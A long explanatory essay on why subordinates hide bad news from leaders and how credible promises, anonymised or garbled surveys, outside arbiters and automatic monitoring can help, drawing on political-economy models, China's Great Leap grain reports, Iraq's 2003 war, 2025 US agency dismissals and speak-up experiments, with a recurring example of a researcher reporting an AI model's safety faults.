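A would-be ruler therefore has a reason to create a body that could overthrow him, since he may find no supporters without one. In the example, a ruler who deals with each captain separately cannot credibly recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. If his captains can desert him but not depose him, that limit rises to about 16. If they can depose him, he can still recruit against rivals with 38.

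In the reputation model, the risk of losing office weakened the promise, because a ruler who will probably fall next year anyway has little reason to behave well. Here the risk makes the promise credible, because the ruler will fall only if he cheats a supporter, which gives him a strong reason not to.

Myerson's captains enforce a leader's promise to pay them. They could enforce a promise not to punish bad news in the same way if they treated a breach against one of them as a wrong to all. People outside the group may not be protected, since Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat those his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Similarly, directors and senior staff might remove an executive who mistreated one of them, but do nothing for a contractor or a newly hired researcher.

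Formal bodies may not help if their members have no power of their own. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state and thus the means to challenge him. By this reasoning, a safety committee whose members the executive appoints and can dismiss adds little to the credibility of a promise not to punish.

Leaders can also stop their supporters from organizing. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who abused their own courtiers, and explains that an established tyrant can create so much suspicion that nobody dares to act with anyone else. He regards such tyrannies as exceptions, because people who foresaw one would not have helped the tyrant to power, but this does not protect a subordinate who has already misjudged a leader.

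Even a well-organized group has to resist the leader's offers to individual members. During an embargo, the few merchants who keep trading become more valuable to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them well, which tempts others to return. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that guilds therefore had to punish members who broke an embargo. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, replied that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to police their members. Researchers who threatened to walk out together would face a similar problem if the company offered a large raise to anyone who stayed.

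In Myerson's model, a captain gains nothing from a false complaint, because turning the others against the ruler ends his own income too. In a real organization, a rival who would gain from the leader's fall may invent a grievance. People with power over a leader can also become hard to remove. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, found that when a prince keeps governors honest by deferring their rewards, they can eventually become an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on the state. An arrangement that protects honest subordinates may therefore also protect incompetent ones.

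### Hiding who reported

A leader cannot take revenge on a reporter he cannot identify, but keeping her name secret may not be enough, because the response to her report can reveal who she is. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows the truth. In the launch example, these could be the chief executive, the manager whose team built the model, and the researcher.

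The manager warns the researcher that he will punish her if the executive investigates the model. If the executive investigates only when she complains, an investigation proves to him that she complained. If the threat keeps her silent, there is no investigation, and the manager never has to carry it out.

The executive can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating without a complaint and sometimes not acting on one. Suppose the executive investigates 60% of the time after a complaint and 30% of the time without one. Complaining then raises the researcher's chance of punishment by 30 percentage points instead of 100. The manager must also carry out his threat 30% of the time against a researcher who stayed silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that principals who respond too readily to messages will stop receiving them. In this example, though, the executive does not act on 40%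 of complaints and investigates many sound products.

Surveys can use the same idea. In garbled reporting, software changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random before anyone sees them. Suppose 100 employees answer honestly when asked whether they have a complaint about their manager, and 10 say "yes". If the software flips 20% of the 90 "no" answers, or 18, the manager sees 28 "yes" answers, of which only 10 (36%) are real. Any of the 28 employees can plausibly blame the software.

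The executive can still work out how common complaints are. If *f* is the share of "no" answers that the software flips and *s* is the share of recorded answers that read "yes", the true share is (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). Here that is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%. If the software randomly decides whether to flip each "no" separately, the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points for 100 employees and half a point for 10,000. Flipping half of the "no" answers would protect people better, since only 18% of the recorded complaints would be real, but it would double the error.

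In an older method, randomized response, respondents randomize their own answers. They might toss a coin in private and say "yes" on heads, whatever the truth. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in theory this is no better than asking people directly, because a frightened employee can say "no" however the coin lands, and "no" remains the safest answer. Garbling randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", so she gains less by lying. When González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried garbling at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer, workers reported more harassment.

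Garbling does not protect anyone from a manager who is willing to punish all 28 people to get at the 10. It also requires someone other than the manager to run the software, because otherwise employees have to believe the manager's promise not to look at the original answers. It suits questions to which many people might answer "yes". If only one researcher tested whether the model helps people break into networks, a detailed account of the fault identifies her even without her name.

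The method produces false complaints by design, so an executive who investigated all 28 recorded "yes" answers would waste 18 investigations. Malicious answers would also inflate the estimated rate of complaints. If 5 of the 90 employees without a complaint said "yes" out of spite, the software would flip 17 of the other 85 answers to "yes", bringing the recorded total to 32. The executive would then estimate the rate at 15% instead of the true 10%, and nobody could find or discipline the five employees who lied.

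### An outsider who enforces the promise

A leader can also give someone else the power to penalize a broken promise. Suppose a company deposits an amount *D* with an arbiter, who takes the money if the company retaliates. If π is the chance that the arbiter detects the retaliation and rules against the company, the leader keeps the promise when

*G* ≤ δ*V*/(1 − δ) + π*D*.

An impatient leader with a δ of 0.5 might gain 3 by punishing a reporter. If *V* is 1, reputation offsets only 1 of this gain. A deposit of 5 makes up the difference if an arbiter catches 40% of cases, but the deposit must be 20 if the arbiter catches only 10%. The lower detection rate may well be more realistic, since a manager can disguise retaliation as an ordinary poor review.

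A leader who pays a subordinate in advance doesn't need to prove anything. In Myerson's model, even an absolute ruler can sometimes win over a new captain by paying him, before he fights, as much as he would earn in the average interval between challenges. The payment shows that the ruler has not hired more captains than he means to keep. A company could similarly let a researcher's shares vest before she begins testing, so it could not take them back. She could still lose her future pay and her career.

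Arbiters can help even if they cannot seize money. Milgrom, North and Weingast studied the private judges of medieval trade and showed that a trader's reputation in the whole community could give the trader a reason to deal honestly with each member, even where any two traders seldom met. Similarly, a researcher choosing an employer might ask an arbiter how a company had treated earlier reporters, including those it punished too quietly for outsiders to notice.

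Outside protection also attracts false claims. If the arbiter pays the deposit to the researcher, the researcher has a reason to invent retaliation. Giving the deposit to a charity removes that reason but leaves a real victim uncompensated. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work may also accuse the company of misconduct so that the law will protect her from dismissal.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found in a laboratory experiment that protection led to more reports, but that unfounded ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. In an invented example, an investigation takes 1 unit of a prosecutor's effort and exposing real misconduct is worth 2, so investigating is worthwhile only when at least half of the claims are true. With 8 true claims and 12 false ones, the prosecutor does nothing, and the 8 honest employees have taken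 a risk for no result. According to *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the paper, a stricter rule, which based protection on facts rather than on the employee's belief, reduced the problem. If that rule left 6 true claims and 2 false ones in the example, investigating would be worthwhile again, although two honest employees who lacked proof would now stay silent.

Harsher penalties for leaders can make accusations less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who may abuse several subordinates, whose reports nobody can verify. If a conviction would ruin him, an abuser who has harmed one person has a strong reason not to harm a second, who might support the first one's story. A victim can infer that she is probably the only one and that an unsupported accusation may fail and expose her to revenge, so she is less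 likely to speak. Someone with a grudge may accuse him anyway. In the extreme case, reports become almost worthless as evidence and abuse is common. One remedy in the model is to reduce the penalty.

An outsider cannot do much if the leader can overrule the outsider's decisions. Myerson's ruler, for example, has no court above him and must rely on his captains to enforce his promises. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) similarly treats constitutional limits as rules that work only if they give other self-interested people a reason to oppose the leader.

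Officials may have such a reason if they expect to outlast him. In a model by Dragu and Polborn (2013), officials who carry out a ruler's illegal orders risk punishment once he loses power, so they put less effort into them. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy carried out well to an illegal one carried out badly. Officials could resist an unlawful order to punish a subordinate for an honest report in the same way. But officials have to guess what their colleagues will do, so the same law may restrain one ruler and not another, depending on whether their officials expect one another to obey.

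## Evidence from governments: false figures and misjudged wars

Few governments leave a record of both what officials reported and what was true, so economists and political scientists have relied on satellite images, leaked emails, harvest figures that statisticians later corrected and, in Iraq, files that an invading army captured.

### China's grain reports

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivize China's farms and rapidly industrialize the country. He made senior colleagues who had urged caution confess their mistakes openly, and some provincial leaders lost their posts for similar doubts. Local officials began competing to report the biggest harvest. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September officials in Qinghai claimed 64 tons, and officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tons of rice per hectare.

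*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the grain output that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with their real output. Every province exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13%. Sichuan reported double its real harvest, and Shandong reported 50 million tons when it had grown about 12 million.

Mao's ministers knew that harvest reports were inflated and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture discounted the local claims and put the national harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The real figure was about 200 million. His correction was far too small because nobody in Beijing knew how much the provinces had exaggerated.

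The government then planned around grain that did not exist. It reduced the area sown, took more grain from farmers in 1959 although the harvest had fallen by 15%, and exported 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. National relief began only in 1961, when the toll fell to about 2 million.

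No document settles whether Beijing knew about the famine, so Fan and colleagues infer what each level of government knew from what it did with the grain it controlled. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to return to hungry villages, and Beijing decided how much to move out of each province. In 1959, for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–1957 average, its officials returned about 15 extra tons to the villages. Beijing took no less from such provinces. When Fan and colleagues measured the famine by deaths instead of harvests, they found that Beijing had taken more from the provinces where more people were dying. Beijing began to take less from provinces with poor harvests in 1961, by about 12 tons for every 100 tons of shortfall. The system was capable of responding earlier, since Beijing had reduced its demands by about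 28 tons for every 100 in the flood year of 1954.

The study's weakest step is inferring what the government knew from how it moved grain, because a government that knew about the famine but put its factories and exports first might have moved grain the same way. Fan and colleagues answer that peasants were the party's base, that the famine badly damaged Mao's standing, and that he reversed his policies once he understood its extent. Some historians disagree. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and demanded still more grain. He quotes minutes from March 1959 in which Mao says it is better to let half the people die so that the other half can eat, although other scholars read that remark as a metaphor about cutting the number of industrial projects. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary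 Evidence*, also concludes from Chinese archives that the failure was soon evident and was deliberately ignored.

Both accounts can be partly true. A few local officials did report grain shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and several months later they wrote back that the problem was under control, although the famine had grown worse. The same year, Mao purged his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the campaign and the false harvest reports. Some bad news therefore reached the top, but the response discouraged others from sending more. The corrected harvest figures prove that officials lied, but Mao may still have known about the shortages.

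Some offices had the true figures all along. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

### Growth seen from space

China in 1958 may be an extreme case. To see whether autocracies in general publish flattering figures, Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official economic growth with satellite measurements of changes in their lights at night. Richer places are brighter, and governments cannot easily fake the satellite data.

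Suppose that when a democracy's night-time light increases by 10%, its official output typically grows by 3%. If official output in dictatorships grows by 4% for the same increase in light, the extra percentage point may be exaggeration. Martinez uses this method to estimate that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a country whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

The calculation assumes that economic growth adds as much light in a dictatorship as in a democracy. If dictatorships built more dimly lit factories and fewer bright shopping streets, honest figures would produce the same gap. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an earlier draft of the paper, found that differences in economic structure, urbanization and electrification did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger when a government had more reason to exaggerate,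 as in years of low growth and before elections. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot check, and is absent from foreign trade, which trading partners also record. A difference in lighting is unlikely to explain why some parts of GDP are exaggerated and others are not.

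*Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used the same kind of satellite data and found that democracies over-report growth too, and that a 1% overstatement tended to precede a 0.5% rise in support for the government.

Night lights can show that a published figure is too high, but not who was deceived. Local officials may have misled the ruler, or the ruler may know the truth and have ordered a false figure for the public. Over time, ordering false figures can lead officials to deceive the ruler too, because statisticians learn which numbers keep them safe. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* describes the Soviet census of 1937, whose results displeased the government so much that it executed the officials in charge. Their successors held a new census two years later and reported a larger population.

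### Complaints that went no further

Officials can also mislead a superior without lying. Emails leaked in 2014 from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, a unit of government between the county and the province, show both what the department knew and what it passed on. The department collected complaints that citizens had posted online, sent some of its reports to the province, and kept the others within the prefecture.

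Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, found 1,412 different complaints in the reports from January to November 2014. The department had sent 590 of them, or 42%, to the province. The table shows what happened to the complaints that accused officials of corruption, violence or other lawbreaking.

| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
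| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Accusations against the prefecture made up 5.5% of everything the department had collected but only 2.9% of what the province received. A provincial official who treated the reports as a fair sample would have thought these accusations were about half as common as they really were. The reports could mislead in this way even if every complaint in them was genuine. Residents' complaints about a stinking garbage station, for example, described a real problem that the department had less reason to hide.

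The evidence that the prefecture protected itself remains clear after Pan and Chen allow for other explanations, such as how many people a complaint affected and whose job it was to handle it. It is much less certain that the prefecture protected friendly counties, because that result passes only a loose statistical test. The study also covers only one prefecture and one channel. Prefecture leaders may have told the province about scandals by telephone, and nobody knows who leaked the emails or whether some are missing.

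About 84% of the complaints appeared on websites that the prefecture could not censor, where provincial officials could have read them. The prefecture apparently relied on its superiors not to look, and the study found no sign that they looked.

### Advice before a war

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost points out that since 1945 governments have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. He argues that the outcome depends partly on the rules for how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader.

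Under what Jost calls integrated institutions, these agencies all take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and dispute one another's information. Under siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader separately, so nobody can catch its mistakes or lies. Under fragmented institutions, the leader decides largely without them, and officials have little reason to gather information. Jost classified the arrangements of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of the book, reports that governments with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than the rest, and that the type of institution predicted success better than whether a country was a democracy.

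Pakistan's attack on the Kargil heights in Kashmir in 1999 illustrates the siloed type. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved the army's plan believing that other countries would not object strongly. Pakistani diplomats knew that they would, but Sharif had no regular way to check the generals' advice against what the diplomats knew. U.S. President Lyndon Johnson made decisions about Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches instead of in the National Security Council. He escalated the war even though several rounds of war games had forecast that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the south.

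Leaders may accept worse advice because well-informed officials are dangerous to them. An official who can explain why a war will fail can explain it to a rival, a newspaper or a general planning a coup. Mao listened to a range of officials in a crisis with Taiwan in 1962. By 1969, when he ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, he distrusted his officials and had cut himself off from them. Diplomats who doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe kept quiet. Jost, in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, finds that arrangements that cut leaders off from their officials in this way help explain most of China's miscalculations between 1949 and 2012.

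Because leaders choose their own institutions, the statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the leader. An insecure ruler might both shut out his diplomats and take risky action abroad, and that action might have failed even with good advice. Mastro adds that officials often lack good information themselves, and that leaders tend to fit accurate reports to what they already believe. Johnson's war games support her second point, because they produced a forecast and it is far from certain that hearing it in a better-run meeting would have changed his mind.

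### Saddam Hussein's generals

Iraq is unusually well documented because the United States captured both the government's files and many of the people who had written them. *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study for the US military by Kevin Woods and colleagues, used captured documents and interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis to work out how Saddam Hussein had understood the 2003 war.

Saddam Hussein wrongly believed that France and Russia would prevent an invasion and that the Americans would not accept the casualties of a march on Baghdad. In December 2002, senior commanders learned of a new plan to defend the capital in concentric rings. Raad al-Hamdani, who led a corps of the Republican Guard, thought it unworkable and objected, but was told that Saddam had already approved it. On April 2, 2003, Hamdani warned that the main American force was coming through a gap near Karbala,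 southwest of Baghdad. The defense minister told him that Saddam thought this was a trick and expected the real attack to come from Jordan. American tanks drove into Baghdad three days later.

Saddam's subordinates had learned to be careful long before. Woods and colleagues describe a meeting in 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly, at which Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that Saddam step down temporarily to make peace easier. Saddam had Ibrahim killed, and the other ministers then insisted that Saddam stay. Accounts of why Ibrahim died differ, but a minister who believed this account would not have offered frank advice again.

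Secrecy also kept officials ignorant of one another's work. Months after the invasion, some officials in American custody still thought Iraq might have chemical or biological weapons hidden somewhere.

The interviews are the weak part of this evidence. The witnesses were prisoners who had lost a war, and each had good reason to say that he had seen the truth and that Saddam would not listen. Hamdani's account, for example, is very favorable to himself. The captured files are more reliable because the people who wrote them did not expect Americans to read them, but they do not include the objections that generals were too frightened to make.

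### Petitions, elections and inspections

Rulers know that their officials hide things, and many have tried to get around them by letting the public complain. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments and got an answer from about a third. Counties answered more often when the writer threatened to tell higher levels of government. The threat worked because county officials did not want their superiors to hear complaints. That also gives officials a reason to block complaints, as the leaked prefecture emails show. A petition system therefore informs a ruler best when complaints do not pass through the officials they are about.

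A ruler can learn from elections even when he controls who may stand. Michael Miller, in *Elections, Information, and Policy Responsiveness in Autocratic Regimes* (2015), found that when a ruling party did unexpectedly badly, the government afterwards tended to spend more on education and welfare and less on the military, and he infers that the rulers had learned from the vote. But the information can come too late. In June 1989 Poland's communists held an election in which they reserved 65% of the seats in the main chamber for themselves and their allies. The opposition movement Solidarity won all the remaining seats and 99 of the 100 in the new senate, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity. Like a free press, an election informs the public as well as the ruler, and the results give him very little indication of why he is unpopular.

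Inspections avoid that danger because the ruler can keep the findings to himself, but local officials have time to prepare for a visit. Chinese leaders toured the countryside regularly during the Great Leap Forward, and Fan and colleagues describe how local officials staged what they saw. When word of mass deaths in the Xinyang district reached Mao in October 1960, he sent colleagues to several regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Liu Shaoqi, the country's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961 and came back knowing how bad things were. Bodyguards and natives of a district can talk to people who have no reason to mislead them. But nobody can govern a large country through such visits, and by then the famine had been killing people for two years.

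Some leaders prefer numbers their officials have not thought to falsify. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the official growth figures were unreliable. This works best while few people know which numbers the leader watches.

### Automatic air-pollution monitors

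China later removed local officials almost entirely from air pollution reporting. The central government judged cities partly on their air quality, but the cities ran the monitoring stations and sent in the results. From 2012 onward, the government replaced their reporting with automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing and made them public.

Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Cities switched to the new system on different days. Changing how air is measured doesn't make it dirtier, so a sudden jump in a city's readings on the day of its switch must come from the measurement. The economists compared readings before and after the switch 654 times, using the date for each city. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately after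 automation and stayed higher. For every 100 units that the machines found, the old system would have reported about 74.

The false readings had affected ordinary people as well as Beijing. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the air was cleaner than it was.

The jump does not show how much of the old error was deliberate. Manual measurements can be wrong through carelessness as well as dishonesty, and a new instrument may read differently from an old one. But carelessness should make figures too high about as often as too low, and these errors favored the officials who reported them.

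Sensors also need to be protected from tampering by people whom the readings could embarrass. In 2016, environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of automatic monitors to lower the readings, and a court convicted them the following year. Automation still helped, because this fraud was cruder and easier to prove than a wrong number in a notebook.

Sensors suit facts that someone can define in advance and that leave a physical trace, such as particles in the air, water in a reservoir or the area under crops. Satellites would probably have exposed a harvest of 450 tons per hectare. No instrument could have told Saddam that his plan for Baghdad was foolish, because that required a soldier's judgment, and none could have told a Chinese province that the police in one of its counties were torturing suspects. The launch example lies somewhere between. Once a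 researcher has found that a model's safeguards fail in long conversations, an engineer can write an automatic test that measures how often it happens. Somebody had to suspect the fault first, and then to say so. (Whether AI can do more of the suspecting is a separate matter.)

### Two dismissals in Washington

In August 2025 the US government fired the heads of two agencies that had recently produced unwelcome findings. Neither case resembles Iraq, and in each, the administration either denied punishing honest work or never said it was doing so.

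On August 1 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the numbers were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad, but gave no evidence. His advisers argued that such large revisions showed the bureau needed new leadership. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the firing groundless. Former officials explained that career staff calculate the figures, that the commissioner sees them only when they are finished, and that the bureau revises them because many employers answer its survey late.

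Later figures partly support the complaint about accuracy but not the charge of rigging. In September 2025 the bureau estimated from tax records that it had overstated employment in March of that year by 911,000. An error of that size is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the monthly numbers. But the bureau found the error through a check it makes every year, and published it.

The dismissal did not visibly make the bureau's reports more flattering, either. In September the bureau announced that employment had fallen in June, the first monthly fall since 2020. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of job growth during 2025, a year mostly under Trump, from 584,000 to 181,000. A bureau shading its figures out of fear would be unlikely to publish these. The bureau also follows fixed procedures in public view, so a nervous statistician has little room to soften a number. Fear could still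 do harm more slowly, if good statisticians leave or nobody proposes a new survey that might bring bad news. Such harm would be hard to trace to fear, because fewer people had been answering the bureau's surveys for years and a government shutdown left October 2025 with no official unemployment rate.

On August 22 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials cited a loss of confidence without explaining further. Two months earlier, journalists had obtained the agency's first assessment of American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, in which the agency judged that the strikes had delayed the program by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes obliterated the sites. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a test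 of loyalty.

The administration had a reasonable objection to the assessment, which the agency itself had labeled preliminary and of low confidence. By July the Pentagon said publicly that the delay was closer to two years. But an early estimate can be wrong without being dishonest, and analysts who saw their director leave may not have known whether the estimate was the reason. The effect on the agency's candor remains unknown because outsiders can't compare its reports from before and after the director left, as they can with job figures from before and after McEntarfer's dismissal.

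### Which records survive

Historians could read Saddam's files because he lost a war. Archives often open after a government falls, and badly informed governments may be more likely to fall. Suppose that 50 rulers are well informed and 50 are badly informed, and that 10 of the first group and 25 of the second fall. Historians who can read only the files of those 35 will find bad information in 71% of cases, although it affected only 50% of all the rulers. China's government did not fall, but outsiders know about one prefecture's omissions because of a single leak. Satellite data avoid this selection problem because they cover nearly every country, but they don't show what officials said to one another.

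It is also hard to tell whether an official sent a false report out of fear or incompetence. The best way is to find evidence that the official knew the truth, which some of these studies provide. Chinese provincial officials returned grain to starving villages while still reporting high yields, and the leaked prefecture reports listed accusations that the province never received. For Iraq, the evidence is mostly what the generals claimed afterwards. Rulers who promote loyal but mediocre officials also get subordinates who are both frightened and incompetent, and archives are unlikely to show which failing caused a given mistake.

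Even an official who knowingly lies may be seeking promotion rather than acting out of fear. Mao promoted enthusiasts as well as punishing doubters. Pan and Chen cite research by James Kung and Shuo Chen, which found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain figures during the famine. A promise not to punish them for bad news would have given those leaders little reason to stop.

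## Experiments on speaking up to a superior

An official who hides bad news may be frightened, ambitious or incompetent, and historians can seldom tell which from archives. Experimenters can separate some of these causes by changing one thing, such as a superior's manner, for a randomly chosen group of participants and leaving it the same for the rest. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so if one speaks up more often, the change is probably the reason.

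### Reluctance without a threat

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid passing on bad news because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, including a relationship between messenger and recipient and an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes it as a robust finding.

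People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), psychologists left postcards, as if lost, on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its addressee, either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. They had no reason to fear a stranger's anger, though some may just have thought good news more worth delivering.

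A later experiment, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, tested whether messengers who hesitate to give bad news are protecting themselves or the recipient. Its 309 participants had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. If they were mainly worried about how they looked, they should have been less reluctant to give bad news when nobody could see them. They were equally reluctant in all three cases, which better fits a private fear of distressing the other person.

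A promise not to punish does not reduce this kind of reluctance. The researcher in the launch example may dread ruining the chief executive's week even if she knows her job is safe. However, none of these experiments involved a boss, and sparing a stranger's feelings is a weak motive for hiding a fault that could harm thousands of people. That motive probably explains a delay or softened wording better than it explains months of silence.

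### A surgeon's manner

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014), 55 medical students each assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The students had just practiced the basic steps, burning tissue and then cutting it, so they knew enough to recognize a mistake. The surgeon was encouraging toward 28 randomly chosen students and discouraging toward the other 27, and then made an error. More of the encouraged students challenged the error.

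The trial cannot measure the effect precisely, because each student counts for almost 4 percentage points. If the surgeon's manner made no difference and half of all students spoke up, chance would produce a gap of 20 points or more about one time in seven. The trial also had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the gap could come from encouragement, discouragement or both.

Open-door policies do little to reassure employees, but a few friendly words from the surgeon apparently reassured the students. They had never worked with him and would not depend on him for a job, so they had little reason to doubt him. Employees have more reason to doubt a leader, because they have usually seen what happened to the last person who objected.

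Training subordinates to be braver may achieve less. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) tested whether a workshop made practicing anesthesiologists in Boston more likely to speak up in simulated operations where the problem came from a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anesthesiologist. It did not. The participants were experienced doctors rather than students, so the two trials differ in more than whose behavior the experimenters tried to change.

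### Garbled answers at a garment manufacturer

González Torres and colleagues surveyed workers in Bangladesh who had real jobs and supervisors. The workers' employer has more than 25,000 workers, and its senior managers had asked for help in hearing from them directly. Interviewers from a university institute interviewed 2,245 workers from two plants by phone, outside working hours. About four in five of those interviewed were women, and 93% of the managers at the plants were men.

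The interviewers asked about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment. For each, they read a list of actions and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them to the worker against his or her will in the past year. The physical harassment list ranged from tripping to stabbing, and the sexual harassment list from remarks to forced sexual favors. Workers gave one "yes" or "no" answer to each list, without saying which actions had occurred.

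The economists randomly assigned about half the workers to answer directly. For the others, the survey system changed one in five "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this before asking the questions. Some interviewers also chatted about family and hobbies first, to build trust, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. One interviewer entered the answers incorrectly, so the economists discarded that person's 101 interviews.

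The table shows how many workers reported harassment, with the artificial "yes" answers removed. The last column gives an estimate of how many would have told the company through its own complaint channels, based on what the directly questioned workers said they had already reported.

| Supervisor's behavior | Reported when asked directly | Reported with garbling | Reported through company channels |
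|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

González Torres and colleagues estimate that garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. The last two figures are larger than the table suggests because the comparison group is smaller and reported less of both. It consists of the roughly 390 workers who answered directly, without the extra conversation, and named their team. Only about six of them reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment, so a few more reports from this group would have made the percentage increases much smaller. The increases in percentage points are more stable, at between 4 and 5 for each type, with a plausible range of about 2 to 7.

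Neither the friendly conversation nor leaving out the team's name had a clear effect alone. But workers who got both along with garbling reported threats more often than would be expected from the three separate effects, perhaps because garbling protects only people who trust the interviewer to do it.

#### Why workers reported more

Workers might have said "yes" more often because the procedure confused them. The interviewers checked for this with two questions, and about 9% of the workers got at least one wrong. When the economists counted all those workers as having reported nothing, garbling still raised reports of each type by more than 3.5 points.

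Another possibility is that the explanation made the interviewers seem trustworthy, since it included the assurance that "it's safe to report an issue". To test this, the interviewers asked everyone a fourth sensitive question without garbling, about whether the supervisor had blocked a request for leave or demanded favors for passing it on. Workers who had just answered garbled questions were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests they understood that only the garbled answers were protected. González Torres and colleagues still think the reassuring words may have played a part, and propose a trial that uses the same words but changes only one answer in 100.

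Some workers may also have used the protection to falsely accuse a supervisor. Workers who wanted the supervisor's job would be the most likely to do this, and the factories informally expect supervisors to have eight years of schooling. Garbling did not consistently affect workers with that much schooling more than others. This is reassuring, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows which reports were true.

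Garbling raised reports of threats by 12 points among men and 3 among women. The estimated effect on reports of sexual harassment was also larger for men, but the sample contained too few men to rule out chance. A company that expected only women to need protection would have missed much of the increase in reporting.

#### What the managers could learn

The company's own channels would have reached only about a quarter of the workers who were willing to report threats or sexual harassment with garbling, and about a sixth of those willing to report physical harassment. Even the figures obtained with garbling are probably too low, because some victims will still have answered "no".

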